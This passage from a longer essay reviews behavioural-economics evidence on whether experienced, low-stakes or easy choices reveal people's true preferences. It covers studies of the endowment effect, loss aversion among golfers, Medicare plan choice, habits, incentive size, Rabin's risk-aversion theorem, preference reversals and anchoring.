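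Cubitt and colleagues reviewed experiments of this design and found the familiar violations of expected utility theory. A well-known example is that most people prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, yet prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four, which under the theory should not change anyone's preference. Cubitt and colleagues concluded that the discovered preference hypothesis gives no good reason to doubt that these effects are real.

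A single paid choice gives a person little chance to learn, though. In *Subjective probability weighting and the discovered preference hypothesis*, Gijs van de Kuilen had participants make a series of similar decisions. Those who saw the result of each choice immediately came closer to taking probabilities at face value, but those who made the same number of choices without feedback did not, so repetition alone was not enough.

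Practice may make people's choices more consistent without helping them discover their own preferences. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden raised this possibility in *Do Anomalies Disappear in Repeated Markets?* (2003). They ran repeated auctions and found signs that bids drifted towards the price in the previous round. A bidder who copies the market price will look increasingly consistent, even as her bids become a worse guide to what the thing is worth to her. Daniel Kahneman did not accept Plott's hypothesis either. In *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (2024), Sugden notes that this seems inconsistent with the original paper on prospect theory, in which Kahneman and Tversky called departures from expected utility theory "normatively unacceptable" and argued that people would normally correct them if they could.

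### Trading cards

Much of the evidence on market experience concerns the endowment effect, in which people ask more to give up something they own than they would have paid to get it. In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (1990), Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler gave coffee mugs to a random half of their participants and opened a market. Since chance had decided who got a mug, about half the mugs should have changed hands, but trade always fell well short. Tokens with a fixed cash value traded as expected, so the cost and bother of trading could not explain the shortfall. The effect persisted although participants had chances to learn.

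An hour-long laboratory market may be too short for people to learn much. *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (List, 2003) studied markets where people trade for years. At a sports-card show, List gave each participant one of two pieces of memorabilia for filling in a survey, then offered to swap it for the other. If ownership makes no difference, about half the participants should swap, whichever item is more popular. For example, if 70% of people prefer item A, 30% of those given A and 70% of those given B will swap, which averages 50% if the groups are the same size. Professional dealers swapped nearly half the time, and other visitors only about a quarter of the time. Visitors who traded often behaved much like the dealers.

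This comparison can't show whether trading teaches people to part with things, because people who already find that easy may be the ones who become traders. List tried to separate the two explanations statistically in 2003, and later ran an experiment to do it directly. For *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (2011), which reuses the 2003 paper's title, List recruited 60 visitors to a show near Chicago who typically made no trades in a month. He assigned them to two groups by the hour they reached his table. One group received about $25 worth of cards to trade with, and a ticket for a lottery with a $500 prize for every trade they made over the following months. The other group received neither. Everyone took the swapping test in September, December and February, with different items each time.

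| Share who swapped | September | December | February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraged to trade | 10% (3 of 30) | 34% (10 of 29) | 55% (16 of 29) |
| Not encouraged | 13% (4 of 30) | 11% (3 of 28) | 21% (6 of 29) |

Since September's rates were almost equal, the later gap is unlikely to reflect who joined which group. List names two other explanations that he can't exclude. The gap could be due to chance, because the groups were small. Or, after six months of being rewarded for trading, people may have felt that he wanted them to trade. The second explanation is a serious concern because the test asked them to do exactly what he had rewarded.

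The test has another limit that matters more for learning values. A swap rate near 50% is good evidence that ownership no longer biases the group, but it doesn't show that each person went home with the item she preferred, because people who each tossed a coin would also swap half the time. A trader may also lose the bias because she stops caring which item she has.

Later research supports part of List's result. Engelmann and Hollard, in *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the "Endowment Effect"* (2010), separated uncertainty about which item one wants from uncertainty about trading itself. They forced some participants to trade away what they owned in a series of exchanges. In a later test, these participants were no longer reluctant to trade. If market experience works the same way, beginners held back because they were uneasy about trading, and their reluctance was little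 evidence of which goods they preferred.

But experience doesn't always eliminate the endowment effect. In *Endowment Effects in the Field*, Anagol, Balasubramaniam and Ramadorai (2017) followed 1.5 million Indian investors who had entered lotteries for shares in companies about to go public. Winners and losers could both trade the shares afterwards, so their holdings should have become similar. Winners were still more likely to hold the shares one, six and 24 months later. The gap was smaller among investors with more experience of such offerings, but it remained among the most experienced.

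Exposure to markets can also go with a larger endowment effect. Apicella, Azevedo and colleagues, in *Evolutionary Origin of the Endowment Effect* (2014), tested the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in northern Tanzania. Those living in isolated areas showed no effect, while those with more contact with markets did. The more exposed group swapped only about a quarter of the time, according to Lerner (2013), in *Penn researchers test economic theory among hunter gatherers*. People may learn the bias from market societies, or everyone may have it and social pressure in the more communal camps may hide it. Contact with tourists gives much less direct experience of trading than making hundreds of trades does, so this result is compatible with List's.

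In *The Endowment Effect in the General Population*, Fehr and Kübler (2022) gave German households a towel or a notebook and let them exchange it, and 32% did. Willingness to exchange was related to owning shares. As with List's dealers, this may be because people learn to trade by investing, or because people who are already more willing to trade are more likely to invest.

### Did the traders learn, or did they change?

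Even if trading experience reduces the endowment effect, an observer still has to decide whether the beginner was making a mistake. *Trading changes how brain processes selling decisions* (UChicago News, 2016) describes brain scans in which experienced traders, while selling, had less activity in an area often associated with pain and negative emotion. Researchers saw a similar reduction in novices after paying them to trade on eBay for two months, and concluded that experience lessens the emotional pain of selling.

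On this account, a beginner who refuses to sell her mug may be right, because selling it would hurt. Experience then changes what she feels, and arguably what she values, rather than making her better at getting what she values. List instead prefers the explanation that people overestimate how much giving something up will hurt. If so, the beginner was wrong about her own feelings, and the experienced trader has corrected that error.

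List uses this idea to estimate what beginners really want. In an earlier study, experienced people asked about $17 less than beginners for the same good and offered only $2 to $4 more for it. If the experienced people's figures are correct, a beginner's true valuation lies much closer to her buying price than to her selling price, and List suggests the formula

true value = (17 × buying price + 3 × selling price) / 20.

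By this formula, a beginner who would pay $10 for a card but demand $30 to give it up values it at $13. He says that much more research is needed before anyone adopts such an approach, but it is a fully worked example of trusting one set of choices and using them to correct another. The formula assumes that experienced and inexperienced traders have the same underlying values. If trading changes those values, $13 is what the card would be worth to the beginner once she had become an experienced trader.

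### Payoffs of a familiar size

Familiarity may also affect how precisely people perceive the options. In *Efficient Coding and Risky Choice*, Frydman and Jin (2020) tested the theory that the brain has limited capacity for representing numbers and uses it mostly for numbers that occur often. In two preregistered experiments, they varied how often participants saw payoffs of different sizes and recorded their choices between risky and safe options.

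In the first experiment, participants' risk taking was more sensitive to differences between payoffs when they saw such payoffs frequently. In a follow-up task without gambles, participants had to say which of two numbers was larger, and they were faster and more accurate with numbers they had seen more often. Risk preferences can't explain that result, so some of the effect in the first experiment probably comes from perception.

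This gives some support to trusting familiar choices. In the noisy-choice model, it means that β is larger for amounts a person usually deals with. A woman who shops with a weekly budget may distinguish sharply between spending $40 and $45 but see little difference between a $400,000 mortgage and a $450,000 one. As with complex lotteries, an observer who holds β fixed will conclude that she hardly cares about the extra $50,000.

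The second experiment is less encouraging. When Frydman and Jin made large payoffs more common, participants perceived the attractive side of a gamble more accurately and took more risk. Recent experience therefore changed how much risk people took as well as how reliably they chose. An observer would measure a different attitude to risk in the same person after a session of mostly small payoffs than after one with many large payoffs, even though she would be used to the amounts in both. Frydman and Jin (2023), in *On the Source and Instability of Probability Weighting*, report a similar result for probabilities, with people's valuations responding more to the probabilities they expected to meet often.

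### Professional golfers

In *Is Tiger Woods Loss Averse?* (2011), Devin Pope and Maurice Schweitzer tested whether experience removes loss aversion by studying professional golfers, who practise their skill more than almost anyone and compete for large prizes. The player who takes the fewest strokes over the whole tournament wins, so a stroke saved counts the same on every hole. But each hole has a par, the number of strokes a good player should need. Making a putt for par avoids what looks like a loss, while making a putt for birdie, one stroke under par, earns what looks like a gain.

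Pope and Schweitzer analysed more than 2.5 million laser-measured putts from the PGA Tour. Players holed birdie putts about two percentage points less often than comparable par putts, and their birdie attempts tended to be more cautious. Even the best players, including Tiger Woods, showed the pattern.

Practice had clearly made these golfers very good at putting, and a gap of two percentage points is small. A player sees right away whether a putt goes in, but gets hardly any feedback on the bias. If he holes about half his putts from some distance, he would have to compare several thousand of each kind to tell a two-point gap from luck. An experienced person can therefore repeat the same small error for a whole career.

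Calling it an error assumes something about what golfers value. Perhaps some of them hate going over par and would give up a little prize money to avoid it. Pope and Schweitzer can judge the putts because the total score decides the tournament, and it is reasonable to think that professionals care mostly about that. Most decisions have no official score, so they are harder to judge this way.

### Choosing a drug plan every year

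Since 2006, older Americans have been able to buy prescription drug insurance from private companies through Medicare Part D. They can change plans once a year, so they face the same kind of decision repeatedly.

Older Americans' early choices of Medicare drug plans were poor by the usual standards. In *Choice Inconsistencies among the Elderly* (2011), Jason Abaluck and Jonathan Gruber estimated that people gave much more weight to a plan's premium than to its out-of-pocket drug costs, though a dollar of either should matter equally. People also put almost no value on protection against unusually high costs. Abaluck and Gruber calculated that people's welfare from these plans would have been 27% higher if everyone had chosen rationally.

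Researchers disagree about whether people learned to do better. Jonathan Ketcham and colleagues, in *Sinking, Swimming, or Learning to Swim in Medicare Part D* (2012), compared the same people's choices in 2006 and 2007. Overspending fell by $298 on average, and 81% of the sample improved. People who had overspent most in 2006 improved most, as did those who switched plans, and people were more likely to switch if they had overspent. This looks like learning, but people who overspend unusually heavily one year tend to overspend less the next even if they learn nothing.

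Abaluck and Gruber reached the opposite conclusion in *Evolving Choice Inconsistencies in Choice of Prescription Drug Insurance* (2016). Using government records, they found that the savings people missed by not picking the cheapest plan grew over time. They attributed most of this growth to changes in the plans on offer rather than in how people chose among them, and they estimated little learning by individuals or by groups who had entered the programme together.

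Both results could be true if many people fixed a glaring mistake after the first year and then stopped looking while the plans around them changed. Someone who never switched may have had a good plan in 2007 and a bad one by 2010. Observers have reason to be cautious, since economists with detailed records of what people bought and what it cost them could not agree on whether practice had improved their choices. Both sides also judge the plans mainly by money and risk, so they would count someone who pays extra for an insurer she trusts as making a mistake.

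### When experience can be trusted

Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and other experts whose quick judgements were often excellent. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough that the signs a person can observe predict what happens, and the person must have had a chance to learn these regularities through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

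Fire commanders can meet both conditions, because buildings burn in fairly regular ways and a commander soon sees whether he was right. People who pick individual shares mostly fail the first, because the information available to them predicts prices very poorly, so even years of experience can't teach them a reliable pattern. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who believed he could tell which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and his predictions kept coming true because he was infecting them.

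Kahneman and Klein warn that people's confidence in their intuitions is a poor guide to whether the intuitions are right. Someone who has learned a false pattern may feel as sure as someone who has learned a real one, so asking people how confident they are in their choices can't identify which choices to trust.

These conditions help to explain the mixed results. A card trader can compare prices around the hall and find out the same day whether she got a bad deal. A Medicare patient chooses once a year among plans whose terms keep changing, and she never learns what the plan she turned down would have cost her. Many ordinary choices have the same problem, because people see how the option they chose turned out but rarely learn how the other would have, and most moral choices never get feedback that would show a mistake.

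### Habits

Practice can also make behaviour a worse guide to values. Psychologists study this with outcome-devaluation experiments, in which an animal or person learns to do something for a reward and the researcher then makes the reward unattractive. If the behaviour depends on wanting the reward, it should become less frequent.

In an influential experiment published in 1982, Christopher Adams trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then put some of them off the pellets by making them ill when they ate them. He then let the rats press the lever again without delivering any pellets, so they could not learn anything new from pressing it. Among the rats that had been made ill, those that had made 100 rewarded presses in training pressed less than rats that still liked the pellets, while those that had made 500 pressed about as much. An observer who trusted the most practised behaviour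 would have wrongly concluded that the rats with 500 presses still wanted sugar.

Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported the same pattern in people in 2009. Their participants pressed buttons to earn snacks, for either one day or three, and then ate one of the snacks until they were sick of it. Afterwards, people with one day of training pressed less for that snack, while those with three days kept pressing for it.

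Other researchers have struggled to reproduce the effect. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), by Sanne de Wit and colleagues, reports five failed attempts to create habits through longer training. In 2022, Eva Pool and colleagues published a preregistered experiment run in four laboratories, in which the amount of training had no overall effect. In an exploratory analysis, the effect of training seemed to depend on how stressed participants were, but this still needs to be tested on new people.

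A few days of practice in a laboratory don't reliably make people ignore what they want, but habits do appear when people have little time to think. Robert Hardwick and colleagues (2019) trained people for several days to press specific keys in response to symbols, then changed some of the pairings. Participants who had time to prepare pressed the new keys correctly, but those who had to answer within a fraction of a second often pressed the old ones.

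Familiar surroundings also matter. In *The Pull of the Past* (2011), David Neal and colleagues gave cinema-goers either fresh or week-old popcorn. People who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate about as much of the stale popcorn as of the fresh, even though they didn't like it. People with this habit ate less of the stale popcorn than of the fresh when they were in a meeting room or were asked to eat with the hand they didn't normally use.

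An observer can learn more from whether someone changes her behaviour when its result changes than from how often she has made the choice. If she buys the same coffee every morning and switches soon after the café starts using worse beans, she was probably buying it because she liked it. If she keeps buying it for months while complaining about the taste, her purchases may only show that the café is on her way to work.

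Familiarity is therefore a reason to trust a person's choice when the situation is stable, she soon sees how the choice turned out and has some idea how the alternative would have, and she still adjusts her behaviour in response. Choosing a lunch place near the office often meets these conditions. Smoking doesn't, because the relief comes within seconds and the harm after decades. Buying a house, choosing a career or saving for retirement mostly can't meet them either, since few people do these things often enough to learn from the results, and some results come too late to choose again.

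## Do people choose better when little is at stake?

Few people get much practice at buying houses, but everybody makes thousands of small choices, such as which sandwich to buy, where a mistake hardly matters. An observer might trust these small choices because the person is not frightened or under pressure, so little distorts them, and because relying on a mistaken one does little harm.

The absence of pressure is evidence that small choices reveal people's values, but the fact that mistakes do little harm is not. That fact would be reassuring if the observer used what she learned only for small decisions, but the proposal is to apply it to larger ones too. If she overestimates by 10% how much a woman cares about saving money, the error costs the woman a few cents at lunch and perhaps thousands of dollars in her pension. People also have less reason to avoid mistakes when little is at stake.

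In the noisy-choice model, the difference in value between the options, d, is small when the stakes are low. If β is 1 per dollar of difference, someone choosing between options $3 apart picks the better one 95% of the time, but only about 52% of the time when the options are ten cents apart. So if β is fixed, an observer learns the least from low-stakes choices. To trust them, she must believe that people become much more reliable as the stakes fall. If d shrinks to a tenth of its size, β must grow tenfold to keep the error rate the same.

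### Pressure

The best evidence that high stakes hinder people comes from *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes* (Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues, 2009), which found that very large rewards made performance worse, with some important exceptions. According to a 2005 draft by Ariely and colleagues, 87 residents of a rural town in India played six games that tested memory, dexterity and ingenuity. Players were randomly assigned a maximum reward of 4, 40 or 400 rupees a game. The largest reward was nearly as much as the average person in rural India spent in a month.

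Players with 4 or 40 rupees at stake earned about 36% of the maximum, while players with 400 rupees at stake earned under 20%. In one game, they had to fit nine metal quarter-circles into a frame. A quarter of the low-stakes group and a third of the middle group finished within two minutes, but nobody in the high-stakes group did.

A second experiment offered 24 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology up to $30 or up to $300 for two tasks. With the higher offer, they did better at pressing two keys alternately as fast as they could, but worse at finding the two numbers in a grid that added up to ten. In a third experiment, at the University of Chicago, the pressure came from an audience. Students solved an average of 1.16 out of three anagrams working privately and 0.67 standing in front of the group.

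This is weaker evidence for trusting low-stakes choices than it may seem. In the Indian experiment, players did no better with 4 rupees at stake than with 40, so it shows harm from extreme stakes but no special benefit from tiny ones. The researchers also decided what counted as a good score, so the experiments don't test whether pressure makes people want the wrong thing. A man who fumbles a puzzle with a month's spending at stake still knows he wants the money. Finally, the players had only minutes, while someone choosing a pension can think overnight and ask a friend.

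### Effort

People may also think less about choices that matter less. Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, reviewed 74 experiments that compared participants who earned nothing, a little or a lot for doing well. Most often, higher pay did not change average performance, although it usually made people's responses vary less.

Camerer and Hogarth explain the mixed results by arguing that pay makes people try harder, but effort only helps those with the right mental tools, which they call cognitive capital. Trying harder helps with recall, and in one experiment they describe, participants paid for each item they recalled from a list of accounting checks remembered 12.0 items, against 9.8 for those on a flat fee. In another, participants had a simple formula that correctly predicted which students had won honours 70% of the time. Those paid nothing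 for accuracy mostly used it and got 66% right. Those paid ten cents for each correct prediction tended to use their own judgement instead and got 63% right.

Improvements were more common when researchers introduced pay than when they increased it. Choices with nothing at stake, such as survey answers, are therefore weaker evidence than choices with a few dollars at stake.

Camerer and Hogarth found that people say they are more generous and more willing to take risks when incentives are low than they prove to be when incentives rise. They interpret this as a wish to look good, which costs little to satisfy when little money is involved. If they are right, low stakes can themselves distort choices. But the generosity could also be sincere. Half of $10 is $5 and half of $1,000 is $500, so a person could share the first sum equally and keep most of the second without any change in her values.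 Either way, her splitting $10 evenly is not a good reason to conclude that she wants to split a much larger sum evenly with strangers.

Most of these experiments involved modest sums. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, offered much larger ones to some of the 1,236 university students they tested in Nairobi. Some students could earn a bonus of about $1.30 for a correct answer and others about $130, which was more than the median student's monthly income. The experiment tested four errors that psychologists have studied for decades: giving the first answer that comes to mind, neglecting base rates (for instance, ignoring how rare a disease is when interpreting a positive test), checking the wrong evidence for a rule, and anchoring, which means moving an estimate towards an irrelevant number. The base-rate and rule-checking tasks came in an abstract version and a more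 intuitive one.

| Task | Correct at $1.30 | Change at $130, in percentage points | Extra time spent at $130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer | 38% | +9.9 | 35% |
| Base rates, abstract | 11% | −2.7 | 47% |
| Base rates, intuitive | 25% | +7.5 | 52% |
| Checking a rule, abstract | 19% | −4.8 | 30% |
| Checking a rule, intuitive | 59% | +2.8 | 28% |

The students clearly took the larger bonus seriously, because they spent much longer on every task. But only the improvement on the puzzles was too large to put down to chance. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, the bat costs 100 more than the ball, and the students had to find the price of the ball. The first answer that comes to mind is 10, but anyone who stops to check finds that it is 5, so extra time helps on problems like this one, where checking is enough.

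Anchoring did not change with the size of the bonus. Each student generated a number, either about 20 or about 80, from a phone number and a year of birth, then estimated quantities such as how many minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter. Students with the high number gave estimates roughly 30 higher at each bonus level. Enke and colleagues had asked 68 researchers to predict the results. On average, the researchers expected performance to improve by about a quarter with each increase in pay.

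Random noise of the kind in the noisy-choice model would nearly vanish if d became 100 times larger. These errors persisted, so the students were probably going about the problems in the wrong way, and they were about as confident in their answers at either level of pay. This weakens the case against relying on small choices, since people's errors in them are not just the result of not bothering. It also weakens the case for preferring small choices, because students did about equally well with no bonus and with the small one, so there was no sign that very low stakes led to better answers. That comparison is less secure because the unpaid tasks always came first.

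### Caution grows with the stakes

Those tasks had correct answers. When the right choice depends on taste, changing the stakes can change what people choose. Charles Holt and Susan Laury showed this for risk in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (2002). Participants were given a list of ten choices between a safer gamble, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, which paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher payment rose from 10% in the first row to 100% in the last. Somebody who cares only about average winnings would choose the safer gamble in the first four rows and the riskier one in the rest.

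People took the safer gamble in 5.2 rows on average. When Holt and Laury multiplied the payments by 20, the average rose to 6.0, and at 90 times the original payments it rose to 7.2. At that highest level, the safer gamble paid $180 or $144 and the riskier one paid $346.50 or $9. Multiplying imaginary payments made little difference.

A shift of two rows matters a great deal to an observer who wants to extend the result. A common formula gives a payment of x dollars the utility x^(1−r), where r measures dislike of risk. Under this formula, multiplying all the payments by the same number should not change anyone's choices. A person who switches after five rows has an r of about 0.3, and one who switches after seven has an r of about 0.8. Suppose a woman switches after five rows when the stakes are small and after seven when they are large, and a machine must decide whether to sell, on her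 behalf, an even chance of winning $100,000. With r at 0.3 the chance is worth about $37,000 to her, and with r at 0.8 it is worth about $3,100. A machine that learned from her small choices would turn down an offer of $20,000, while one that learned from her large choices would accept it.

Critics pointed out that participants had faced the large payments after the small ones, so the order could have caused some of the increase in caution. In a 2005 follow-up, Holt and Laury showed each person only one size of payment, and larger real payments still made people more cautious.

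### Rabin's theorem

People were less cautious in Holt and Laury's small gambles than they are with hundreds of dollars. Choices in small gambles can also greatly overstate how cautious people are when more is at stake. In economists' standard account of risk, a person attaches a utility to each level of total wealth and picks the option with the highest average utility. She dislikes risk because her marginal utility, the utility of one more dollar, falls as she gets richer.

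Rabin (2000), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, worked out what this account implies about somebody who turns down small, favourable bets. Suppose a woman always refuses a coin toss on which she would lose $100 or gain $110. This is not a strange thing to do. If u(w) is her utility at wealth w, her refusal means that

u(w + 110) − u(w) ≤ u(w) − u(w − 100).

Because marginal utility never rises, each of the 110 dollars on the left is worth at least as much as the last of them, and each of the 100 on the right is worth at most as much as the lowest of them. Writing u′ for marginal utility,

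110 × u′(w + 110) ≤ 100 × u′(w − 100).

So, because she refuses the bet at every level of wealth, her marginal utility falls to at most 10/11 of what it was every time she becomes $210 richer. Once she is $21,000 richer, an extra dollar matters to her less than a ten-thousandth as much as it does now.

We can work out which large bets she must refuse by adding up the utility of blocks of dollars. Let one unit be the utility she would lose if she lost her first $100.

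On the side of gains, her refusal means that the first $110 is worth at most one unit. The last $100 of that sum must then be worth at most 10/11 of a unit, since later dollars are never worth more than earlier ones. When she is $110 richer, that last $100 is exactly what the bet would put at risk. She refuses again, so the next $110 is worth at most 10/11 of a unit too. The block after that is worth at most (10/11)², and so on. However much she could win, the total never exceeds

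1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + … = 11 units.

On the side of losses, her first and second $100 cost her at least one unit each. If she were $200 poorer she would still refuse the bet, so losing a third $100 must hurt at least as much as gaining $110 from that point would please her. Dollars regained from that lower point are worth at least as much as those in her first $100, so $110 of them are worth at least 1.1 units. The third and fourth $100 therefore cost at least 1.1 units each. The minimum grows by another tenth with every further $200, so losing $1,000 costs at least

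2 × (1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + 1.1³ + 1.1⁴) ≈ 12.2 units.

Since 12.2 is more than 11, she must refuse a coin toss on which she could lose $1,000, even if winning would get her all the money in the world.

A similar result holds even if she would accept the small bet once she was richer. Suppose she refuses it only until she is $11,000 richer, and above that level her marginal utility stops falling. By the same calculation, she would still refuse to risk $1,000 for an even chance of winning $1.6 million.

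In a companion chapter, *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, Rabin accepts that diminishing marginal utility probably explains much of people's dislike of large risks, but it can't explain why they refuse the $100 bet. This is a problem for an observer who trusts low-stakes choices. If she takes the woman's refusal of a small bet at face value and applies the textbook theory of risk correctly, she will conclude that the woman's pension should never be invested in stocks.

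### Why people might refuse the $100 bet

Rabin suggested loss aversion as the explanation. If losses count twice as much as gains, losing $100 feels like −200 and gaining $110 feels like +110, so the woman refuses the bet. By the same rule she would accept a coin toss on which she could lose $1,000 or gain $2,500. The absurdity disappears because the rule applies to changes from her current position, not to her total wealth. Cox and Sadiraj defended expected utility theory along similar lines in 2006. According to Schechter's *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2006), they argued that the problem arises when utility depends on wealth but not when it depends on income. Giving up expected utility does not solve the problem on its own, because similar arguments apply to its rivals, as Safra and Segal showed in *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories* (2008). None of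 these arguments settles whether the woman's loss aversion is one of her values, and the same question is disputed for the golfers who putt more carefully for par.

People may also refuse the bet because they judge it on its own. In 1963 the economist Paul Samuelson described a colleague who turned down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $200 but said he would take a hundred such bets. A hundred of them would win $5,000 on average, with about a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing money overall. People meet many small favourable risks over a lifetime, and someone who refuses each one as it comes misses the combined gain.

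Insurance shows the same pattern outside the laboratory. In *(Over)insuring Modest Risks* (2010), Justin Sydnor studied homeowners who paid about $100 a year extra to lower their deductible from $1,000 to $500. Fewer than one in twenty made a claim in a year, so the extra cover was worth less than $25 a year on average. If buying it was a mistake, it cost them about $75 a year, or more than $2,000 over thirty years, which weakens the argument that errors in small choices cost little.

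A more recent explanation is that people perceive sums of money imprecisely. In *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021) propose that the brain represents amounts with some noise and corrects for it by shifting its estimates towards typical amounts, which makes differences between sums feel smaller than they are. Suppose someone perceives a tenfold difference as about sixfold and can choose between a certain $10 and a 58% chance of a larger prize. If she wants only to maximise her average winnings, she should gamble for any prize above about $17.20. But because she underestimates how much larger the prize is than $10, she holds out for nearly $20. She therefore seems to dislike risk, like the people who undervalued Oprea's riskless boxes, even though she cares only about her average winnings.

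How a machine should manage her pension depends on which explanation is right. If she hates losses and would stand by that on reflection, it should protect her from them and accept lower returns. If she refuses bets only because she considers them one at a time, it should invest for her and show her the total. If she misperceives the sums, her refusal is weak evidence of how much risk she wants. An observer could try to tell these explanations apart by offering her a hundred of the bets together, but she could then lose $10,000, so the choice would no longer be low-stakes.

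## Do easy choices express values at all?

In each of the rival explanations of the refused $100 bet, the woman has a settled attitude to losses, risk or money, and her refusal reflects it more or less clearly. Many psychologists doubt that people usually have such attitudes ready. They think a person often works out what she prefers only when she has to choose, from whatever comes to mind at that moment, and they call the result a constructed preference. If this happens in easy decisions too, an observer might learn little from a woman's choice of lunch about what she would choose tomorrow, even if she made no mistake.

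### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published the classic evidence in 1971. They gave people pairs of gambles that were worth about the same on average. In a typical pair, one bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the other had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Participants chose between the two and, at another point, named a price for each. Many chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. In one experiment, 127 of 173 students did this in every pair where they had picked the safer bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern, now known as preference reversal, among gamblers playing with their own money in a Las Vegas casino. Plott, who later proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, ran his own version with David Grether in 1979,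 hoping to show that the effect had no bearing on economics, but the effect persisted.

Suppose a woman chooses a safer bet over a long shot, but prices the safer bet at $4 and the long shot at $5. If she will trade at those prices, a dealer can sell her the long shot for $5, let her swap it for the safer bet, and buy that back for $4. She ends up with no bet and $1 less. Her choice and her prices can't both show what she prefers, though both came from simple questions. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), replying to the philosopher Daniel Hausman in *On the Econ within*, point out that neither method is obviously biased. Choosing and pricing seem to involve different mental operations, and nobody has shown which of them reveals a person's true preference.

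In 1990, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman traced most reversals to overpricing of the long shot. People asked for a dollar price apparently give too much weight to the dollar prize. This finding isn't independent evidence for trusting choices over prices, because the researchers already used choice as the standard. They counted a long shot as overpriced when someone chose a cash sum over it but priced it above that sum.

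### Prices that follow a random number

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) tested how people price ordinary goods, which few people find as unfamiliar as gambles. They showed 55 business students six products with an average shop price of about $70. The students first said whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. Either answer could lead to a real purchase.

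| Average most a student would pay | Lowest fifth of social security numbers | Highest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 |

Students with high numbers offered between two and three and a half times as much as students with low ones. Yet their offers followed a consistent order, with more than 95% of students valuing the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one. The groups with the lowest and highest numbers both offered about 35% more on average for the rare wine than for the other.

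The number may have influenced the students' guesses about shop prices rather than their liking for the goods. The other experiments avoided this problem by using a noise with no shop price, a high-pitched scream played through headphones. After a 30-second sample, some of the 132 participants said whether they would listen again if paid 10 cents, and others if paid 50 cents. Over nine rounds, they then stated the lowest payment they would accept to hear it for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. Those who had considered 50 cents wanted about 60 cents on average, while those who had considered 10 cents wanted about 40. Both groups asked for more when the noise was longer, by similar proportions. The gap did not close, although by the last round everyone knew the noise well.

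The effect persisted with stakes ten times higher and social security numbers used again. It also persisted in auctions of six to eight people. Bids within each group drew closer together, but groups that had started from 10 cents did not converge with groups that had started from a dollar. Agreement among bidders therefore did not show that they had discovered what the noise was worth to them, because the price they moved toward depended on where they had started.

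Ariely and colleagues explain this by supposing that people have a range of acceptable prices instead of a single one. Imagine a woman who might pay anything from $5 to $30 for the average wine and anything from $10 to $50 for the rare one. Somebody offers her the average wine for $25. Her range doesn't determine her answer, but she has to give one, and she says yes. To be consistent, she must then value the rare wine at more than $25, and her later answers follow from the first. If she had said no, her later answers would have been different but just as consistent.

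People who remember their earlier choices and dislike contradicting themselves will pass the consistency tests that economists use to detect stable preferences, even if their preferences are not stable. Orderly demand is also weak evidence of such preferences. Gary Becker observed in 1962 that shoppers who chose at random among the things they could afford would still buy less of a good when its price rose.

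So an observer cannot tell from consistency alone whether a trusted choice reflects a value that existed beforehand. In the noisy-choice model, a woman who never contradicts herself appears to have a high β, so the observer will be confident about a valuation that a different first question would have changed.

Later experiments found weaker effects. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) repeated the procedure and found very little effect with common goods and none with lotteries. *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (Maniadis, Tufano and List, 2014) reran the noise experiment and found a smaller gap that could have been due to chance. *On the effect of anchoring on valuations when the anchor is transparently uninformative* (Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof, 2020) asked a large sample about selling a bottle of wine at a visibly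 random price, and the price did not shift their valuations. So it is probably unusual for an irrelevant number to cause threefold differences. But Becker's point doesn't depend on the size of the effect, and shoppers often see an initial number that looks informative, such as a crossed-out "regular price".

### The rational agent inside the person

Economists who accept that choices depend on context often treat some choices as mistakes. They try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen with full attention and information, unlimited reasoning and complete self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, call this approach "preference purification", a term they take from Hausman. Trusting only easy choices is a simple form of it, which keeps the choices that limits on attention, information, reasoning and self-control should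 affect least.

Infante and colleagues argue that purification treats each person as a rational agent with stable preferences, trapped inside an error-prone psychological shell. They claim only that the method proceeds as if this inner agent existed, not that economists literally believe in it. Psychologists have no theory of how such an agent would form its preferences.

Choosing a free snack is about as easy as a decision can be. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen offered workers one, to be delivered a week later. People who chose in the late afternoon, when most are hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy than people who chose just after lunch, even when the snack would arrive at the same hour. The time of asking is no reason to want a different snack next week, but the result doesn't show whether the healthy or the unhealthy choice was the mistake.

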